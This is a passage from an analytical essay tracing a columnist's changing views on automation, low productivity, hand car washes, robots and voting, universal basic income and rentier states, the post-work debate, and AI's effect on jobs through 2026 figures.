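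Corlett concluded that at least one of the two fashionable forecasts had to be wrong. He did not say which, and he quoted the economic historian Nicholas Crafts as saying that weak recent growth doesn't rule out a surge in the near future.

Franklin's trucker column suggests how weak productivity could be reconciled with a forecast of mass automation, though he doesn't present it that way. If labour shortages hold productivity down until the machines are ready, stagnation can come first and mass automation later. But then nothing observed during the stagnation can count against the forecast, because we would expect weak productivity whether or not mass automation was coming. British productivity was still stagnant when the Resolution Foundation and the LSE reviewed the record in 2022.

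### Hand car washes and the rival explanations

People who blame cheap labour for weak productivity often point to car washes. Duncan Weldon, an economics commentator quoted in Marginal Revolution's *People are Taking the Robots’ Jobs* (2022), says that between 2003 and 2018 the number of automatic roller washes in Britain fell by half while the number of hand car washes rose by half. Robohub's *De-automation is a thing* (2016) repeats similar figures from the journalist Paul Mason, who said the number of rollover machines had fallen from 9,000 to 4,200 in ten years. He put the number of hand car washes at 20,000, with only a thousand of them regulated.

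Mainly Macro's *Immigration and real wages* (2017) sets out the textbook version of what might have happened. Immigration increases the supply of labour, wages fall, and firms switch to methods that use more people and less equipment, so output per hour falls too. Higher profits then lead firms to invest until wages and productivity return to where they were. Even in this model the damage is temporary, so a decade of stagnation requires something else that stops firms from investing.

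Car washes are also too small to matter much by themselves. Mason described the business as "five guys with rags", and five people at each of 20,000 sites would be 100,000 workers, or about 0.3% of the workforce. Even if they had all produced nothing, they would account for only a tiny part of a shortfall of a fifth. The example does show that automation can be reversed when labour is cheap enough, but it is weaker evidence about immigration in particular, because a car wash that ignores employment law can undercut a machine whoever works there.

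The *Wall Street Journal* article, based partly on academic research, has evidence from other industries. It cites research from 2022 which found that Danish companies that could readily hire migrants spent less on robots. Farm productivity had been flat for a decade or more in Britain and the United States, but had grown by around 1.5% a year in Japan and Korea, where immigration policy is more restrictive. The Danish result bears directly on Franklin's claim, but the comparison of countries is much weaker evidence, since Japanese and British farms differ in many ways besides who works on them.

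Average productivity can also fall without anyone becoming less productive. If ten people each produce £40 of output an hour and their firm takes on five more who each produce £20, the average drops to about £33, even though total output has risen and the firm hasn't sold any machines. Some of the apparent damage from low-paid work may be an effect of this averaging.

The dates are a bigger problem for the cheap-labour explanation. Mainly Macro notes that the large increase in immigration from the EU started in 2004. The stagnation that Corlett describes came about four years later, after the financial crisis. When Boris Johnson, as prime minister, promised to end Britain's low-wage model by controlling immigration, the Resolution Foundation replied that both sides exaggerated, and that migration did not significantly raise or lower GDP per head.

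An explanation that starts with the crisis fits the timing better. The Fabian Society's *Making work pay* describes one in which banks' leniency towards struggling borrowers after 2008 kept alive unproductive firms that a normal recession would have closed. It also reports the view that low real wages can lead firms to use more labour and less capital, so Franklin's mechanism may have worsened the slump without starting it. The New World's *Britain has fallen into the productivity trap* adds low investment in skills and infrastructure, poorly trained managers, regional inequality and Brexit. Brexit can explain only the later years. On balance, cheap labour seems to have a real influence in some trades but to explain the national figures poorly.

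### Places and votes

Franklin's remark that robots can't vote implies that the people they replace can, and will. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen examined whether this had already happened. They compared US local labour markets using Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure of robot exposure, and found that support for Trump in 2016 was higher where exposure was greater. They estimated that if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency.

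That is less dramatic than it sounds. Trump carried each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so any influence worth a point would have decided the election, and there were surely several. Still, the study makes Franklin's warning more plausible. Trump seems to have gained from the discontent, but as president he would be held responsible for the next round.

Truckers would be a different electorate from car workers. Factory robots are concentrated in a few industrial regions, whereas truck driving is the most common occupation in 29 states, according to Salman. People also turn to trucking when other work disappears. The largest group of new drivers previously had no job, and many others come from warehouses and building sites. A town that has lost its factory may depend partly on trucking, and driverless trucks would remove that fallback.

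New jobs elsewhere might not help these drivers much. In *A World Without Work*, Daniel Susskind explains that people can be unemployed even when there is work to do, because they lack the skills for it, live in the wrong place or feel that it doesn't fit who they are. All three reasons could apply to truckers. Most have no college education, many have a mortgage, and Franklin thought the hat had worked for Trump because it appealed to working-class industrial pride.

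Franklin's titles on the geography of growth suggest two different approaches. UnHerd published *If we want a more productive economy, we must let our cities grow* in December 2017 and *The Medicis knew how to level up* in February 2022. "Levelling up" was the Johnson government's name for its plan to narrow regional gaps. Bigger cities would help a displaced driver who can move and afford the rent. A driver who can't would need new work in his own town that he is able and willing to do.

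## Basic income, a world without work and AI as an aid to workers: 2017 to 2026

The state could support a displaced driver who found no suitable work through a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every citizen with no conditions attached. Franklin discussed UBI in his earliest column on work, which UnHerd published on 18 October 2017. He thought it was unaffordable for the time being but would become both affordable and necessary in an economy where machines did most of the work. He feared what would then happen to people's political rights.

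### What citizens have to bargain with

Franklin took his argument from Shai Shapira's 2017 Quillette essay, *Universal Basic Income And The Threat of Tyranny*. Shapira argues that a government that gets its revenue from the work of many people has to keep them fairly content, because they can strike or refuse to pay tax, while one that gets it from oil wells needs only the few people who run and guard them. He points out that South Korea and Taiwan grew rich through industry and became democracies, while Qatar and Angola grew rich from natural resources and did not.

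If machines produced nearly all the wealth and the state handed out shares of it, citizens would pay no taxes that they could threaten to withhold, and strikes would not halt production. They could revolt, but governments are usually better at violence. They would depend on the good will of the people in power, which Shapira thought might last one or two generations.

Shapira blames UBI for making citizens unnecessary, but in his own scenario the machines do that. Without a UBI, people in that economy would be just as powerless, and poor as well. If a UBI were introduced while most adults still worked and paid tax, they would keep most of their bargaining power. Franklin is clearer about this, since he says that a UBI would become necessary only because "most of us aren't needed anymore". His headline, which ends "it'll be awful", still makes the payment sound like the cause.

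Franklin leaves out Shapira's second fear, that the minority who still worked might resent financing everybody else and disenfranchise the non-workers to stop them voting themselves higher incomes. This fits badly with the comparison to oil, because if a working minority pays for the UBI, the state still depends on somebody's labour, and the threat comes from fellow citizens as much as from rulers.

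### What oil states show

The evidence in both pieces is a World Bank list of 15 countries where fuels make up at least half of merchandise exports. Franklin observes that few are democracies and that the most obvious exception, Norway, was a democracy long before it had an oil industry. But a list of oil exporters can't show how oil affected their politics. Plenty of countries without oil are autocracies, and some on the list had autocratic rulers before anyone found oil there.

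In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and other factors. One of his explanations, similar to Shapira's, is that a government that needs little tax faces less pressure to answer to taxpayers. Another is that oil revenue pays for repression.

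Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may differ from other states in ways such comparisons miss. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the 19th century, and found that the countries generally did not become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the damage began only around the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue that foreign companies had kept.

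Shapira's pattern is therefore plausible but disputed. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil revenue became dangerous once it flowed directly to rulers, a country whose machines belonged to many competing owners might be in less danger than one whose government owned them all.

Norway is only partly reassuring. It had universal suffrage by 1913 and made its first big oil discovery in 1969, so an established democracy can evidently survive an influx of oil money. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay income tax, so they never lost the leverage Shapira describes. No country has yet tested what happens to a democracy that can do without its workforce.

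Shapira's claim that such regimes care little for their people's welfare is too sweeping. Some oil-rich states are generous, and Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers who feared being overthrown used welfare to win people over. On that account, people whose labour nobody needs can still frighten a government, and may get money that way without getting the vote.

A UBI might help to hold rulers to account. Brookings' *Two reasons why rentier states would adopt universal basic income* proposes that weak oil-exporting states pay their revenue directly to citizens and then tax some of it back, so that people watch how the government spends "their" money. But a government that can stop the payments has little to fear from a tax strike. Kuwait is a less hopeful precedent. In Fair Observer's *From Minneapolis to Kuwait*, Bryn Barnard describes its welfare system as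 close to a UBI and says that pressure to narrow citizenship rises when money is short. Shapira had similarly feared that those who pay would keep finding more people to exclude.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the related argument that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation to function, and that this reason weakens as AI takes over more of the work. Shapira's oil state still needs loyal guards, but Kulveit and his colleagues also consider what happens when a state no longer needs people for its security or administration.

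Franklin's later headlines on basic income were no more favourable. In one from February 2018, he recommended "Universal Basic Vegetables" instead, and another, from May 2019, was *You can keep your free money*.

### Less work without mass unemployment

In his UnHerd column of 15 March 2018, Franklin discussed the post-work movement, which holds that society should aim for much less paid work, or none. He was responding to a *Guardian* essay by Andy Beckett, and his main point was that capitalism had already moved a long way in that direction.

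His figures come from an article by Marian Tupy in *Reason*. Between 1870 and 1987, annual working hours in France, Germany, Britain and the United States fell by 47%, from roughly 3,000 to roughly 1,600. A British man's lifetime working hours fell from 149,700 in 1856 to 88,000 in 1981, even though men were living longer. Franklin also points to the end of child labour, longer retirement, the expansion of higher education and the two-day weekend.

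The history is encouraging, but both series end more than 30 years before the column, so they can't show whether computers continued the trend. The decline was also slow. Annual working hours fell from 3,000 to 1,600 over 117 years, or about 0.5% a year, and at that rate Keynes's 15-hour week would arrive around 2120 instead of 2030.

Franklin names three conditions that made the decline possible: rising productivity, widely shared gains, and people's ability to enjoy their free time. He doubted that all three would last, but he doesn't explain why the gains had been shared. Shapira's argument suggests it was because employers and governments needed workers and had to offer them something. If so, automation could raise productivity while making the gains less widely shared. A society would then be productive enough to work less, but the people with the free time would be unemployed and short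 of money.

The column also disputes the post-work account of history. Beckett quotes the historian Hunnicutt, who calls the modern work ethic an accident produced by 16th-century Protestantism, industrial capitalism and consumer culture. Hunnicutt says earlier cultures regarded work as a means to an end. Franklin replies that people gave work a moral value centuries before Protestantism or capitalism, and cites the Benedictine motto *ora et labora* (pray and work) and the advice in Proverbs that the sluggard learn from the ant.

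The monks are the better example, because for them labour was part of a good life. The ant gathers food for the winter, and Proverbs warns the sluggard of poverty, so work here is a means to an end, as Hunnicutt says. Franklin's stronger point is that the ant has no overseer. He wonders whether post-work writers object to work itself or to its regimentation in factories and offices. Someone who objects only to the regimentation might want better jobs rather than fewer.

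### Blue Labour and the accelerationists

The British Labour Party was having its own version of this argument. Left accelerationists want to speed up technological change in order to move beyond capitalism and wage labour. Their best-known book, *Inventing the Future* (2015) by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, demanded full automation and a universal basic income, and some people around Jeremy Corbyn, then the party's leader, admired its ideas. Blue Labour, a communitarian current in the party, treats work, place and mutual obligation as central.

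Franklin's first column on the dispute, in UnHerd on 28 February 2018, relies on an essay by Jonathan Rutherford of Blue Labour. Rutherford argues that people make their lives through work. They contribute to society, receive esteem in return and support those who can't work. He says a UBI would weaken this reciprocity and increase the power of the market and the state, and that workers instead need more control over their jobs. Franklin concedes to the other side that automation can free people from drudgery, as the washing machine already has.

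His second column, on 1 May, discusses *The humanist left must challenge the rise of cyborg socialism* (Cruddas, 2018), an essay by the Labour MP Jon Cruddas. Cruddas objects to the belief that technology determines history, the dismissal of the nation state, and the hope of using technology to transcend human nature. The first objection bears most directly on jobs. If machines are bound to bring about a better society, politics has little to do, and anyone who resists looks merely nostalgic. Cruddas adds that the accelerationists had replaced the working class with networked, educated young people as the left's natural supporters.

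Franklin's own argument is weak. In UnHerd he quotes the comedian Robert Webb, who had tweeted that he owed his place at Cambridge entirely to privilege. Franklin reasons that if everything is privilege, there can be no merit in work, and that this is what legitimates a post-work society. One tweet about university admissions is too little evidence for that claim. Post-work writers also have their own reasons, which don't require them to deny individual merit. Spencer's *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026) explains that they think work under capitalism is mostly meaningless and that technology could replace it.

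Paul Mason, the journalist who had counted Britain's hand car washes, was one of Cruddas's targets. In his New Statesman reply, *Labour must embrace a post-work future or condemn itself to irrelevance*, Mason (2021) argued that Cruddas had misdescribed the post-work left, which did not think workers were finished or that organising them was pointless. Mason saw every reason to fight for decent, unionised jobs, but he thought there would not be enough of them. Earlier machines created skilled jobs for the people who operated them, he wrote, whereas information technology "destroys skilled jobs faster than it creates them". He wanted automation to break the link between work and wages, though he conceded that a basic income was not the way to win back socially conservative voters.

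So the two sides disagree less about the value of a good job than about how many good jobs there will be. Mason's evidence on that is thin. He contrasts a linotype machine with blogging software and a manned aircraft with a military drone, but a large drone still needs a crew on the ground, and two examples can't establish a trend across an economy. British employment had reached a record just before the pandemic, with professions at low risk of automation growing faster than most. Mason could answer, as Franklin had about automation generally, that the real losses were still to come.

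Rutherford's claim about esteem has better support. Spencer reports that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson cite studies in which people felt better working than living on transfers, and would give up considerable sums to keep working. Acemoglu and Johnson call UBI "defeatist" because it is based on the assumption that work will disappear, even though governments could steer technology towards helping workers. But the studies come from societies where most people work and joblessness carries a stigma. People might feel differently if nearly everyone were out of work. Spencer wants technology to shorten working hours and improve the work that remains, which neither Cruddas nor Franklin would have much reason to oppose.

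### Can capitalism survive abundance?

In 2019 Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the left-wing outlet Novara Media, used the accelerationists' slogan "fully automated luxury communism" as the title of a book. UnHerd reviewed the book that June and called Bastani wrong "in an interesting way". The review is probably by Franklin, who complimented another author in nearly the same words the following year.

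Bastani argues that technology is creating "extreme supply" of energy, information and labour, so that competition drives prices towards zero and production for profit stops working. The reviewer answers that very cheap goods create new uses and new markets, and gives lighting as an example. An hour of light as bright as a 100-watt bulb cost about $150 in today's prices in 1800, $5 in 1900 and 5 cents by the end of the 20th century. Companies still make lights at a profit despite this 3,000-fold fall.

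The example is evidence against Bastani's claim about goods. In his November 2017 column, Franklin argued that people eventually want no more of what machines make cheap, and that growth then slows. The example is also hard to reconcile with that argument, because people went on wanting more light for two centuries.

The lighting example shows that capitalism can survive abundance, but it is much less reassuring about labour, which Bastani included in his list. Abundance lowers the price of light, which benefits everyone who buys it, but it also lowers the price of labour, which is workers' wages. An economy could have thriving companies, very cheap goods and millions of people whose work was worth little.

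The reviewer argued that capitalism had gone wrong because of protection from competition and monopoly control of things that remain scarce, above all land. The reviewer therefore wanted government to take charge of scarce resources and leave abundant ones alone. That is a useful correction, because cheap robots would do little for a tenant whose landlord could raise the rent to match any saving. But the proposal implies some way of sharing the income from land and monopolies, which the reviewer didn't describe.

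Its forecast is that AI systems would be "specific and multiple, not general and singular", and would make workers more productive without replacing them. The most valuable know-how would stay in human heads because nobody could turn it into code. If a single all-powerful general intelligence came to run the economy, the reviewer was willing to see it nationalised.

By 2026 "specific" had turned out wrong. The leading models are general-purpose, and one of them can write software, prove a theorem and draft a contract. "Multiple" was still right, since several companies in the United States and China sell competing models, so the case for nationalising a single all-powerful machine hasn't arisen. But the prediction about workers depended heavily on AI being specific. A general tool can go on to do the parts of a job that a narrow one would leave to a person.

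### Franklin changes sides

The Bastani review argues that AI helps workers, whereas in February 2018 Franklin had expected automation to end millions of jobs. Even if he didn't write that review, he had changed his mind by 4 March 2020. UnHerd lists under his name a review of Susskind's *A World Without Work* from that date, *Are humans heading for the knacker's yard?*, which takes much the same position as the Bastani review.

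Susskind argues that machines are taking on more and more of the tasks people do, which he calls task encroachment. He says AI can do even non-routine tasks, which economists used to think were beyond machines because nobody could write them down as instructions. AI does them in its own way, as chess programs do, without copying human thought. In his view, as machines take on more tasks, they will also meet more of the new demand that used to create jobs for people. Franklin adds the example of smart meters, which replaced meter readers. Engineers didn't have to automate knocking on doors or finding the cupboard, because smart meters made those difficult parts of the job unnecessary.

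He then objects in UnHerd that this is nothing new, because tools have always turned rare skills into routines. A gifted draughtsman can draw a nearly perfect square freehand, but anybody can do it with a plastic ruler. He says tools can't design a cathedral, because creativity requires a conscious mind, and that success at games and pattern recognition is no reason to expect success in most other kinds of work.

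The ruler example is a good answer to anyone who finds AI magical, but it also implies that machines can take over skilled tasks without understanding them. Franklin's expectations about how many tasks they would take over have held up poorly. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This didn't require anyone to settle whether a machine can be conscious, and employers don't need to settle it when deciding whether to replace a worker.

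Franklin also objected that if AI were transforming the economy, employment should be falling and productivity growing much faster, but Susskind had no evidence of either. James Surowiecki had made essentially the same argument against the fear of robots in 2017, when Franklin took the other side. Franklin now blamed manufacturing job losses on outsourcing, offshoring and immigration, although he had earlier cited research on the damage done by robots. He did acknowledge that decisive evidence might still emerge.

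### The figures in 2026

Mass job losses from automation have not clearly arrived. The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026 and unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America (2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The loss is a sign of stalled hiring, but that unemployment rate is low by historical standards. Fortune (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction employed 319,000 more people than its earlier trend implied, although much of that work will end when the buildings are finished.

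The layoff count depends on what companies choose to say. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may not disclose AI's role. The count also excludes jobs lost when firms don't replace people who leave. The unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work, including people who can't or won't do the jobs on offer.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Deloitte's *Is AI driving unemployment?* notes that unemployment has risen across much of the industrial world since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. The Spectator Australia's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026) cites a European Central Bank study of 5,000 eurozone firms, which found that those adopting AI were 4% more likely to hire. However, growing firms may be the ones that buy new technology, and their competitors may be cutting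 staff. Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) finds plenty of evidence that AI helps people do their jobs better, as UnHerd's Bastani review predicted. It also allows that AI might be better at automating jobs than earlier technologies were.

Basic income has returned to British politics. The Spectator article reports that Lord Stockwood, the investment minister, suggested it as a way to support people who lose their jobs to AI. Because so many people still have jobs, a basic income introduced now would go mostly to people who can still strike and whose taxes the government still needs.
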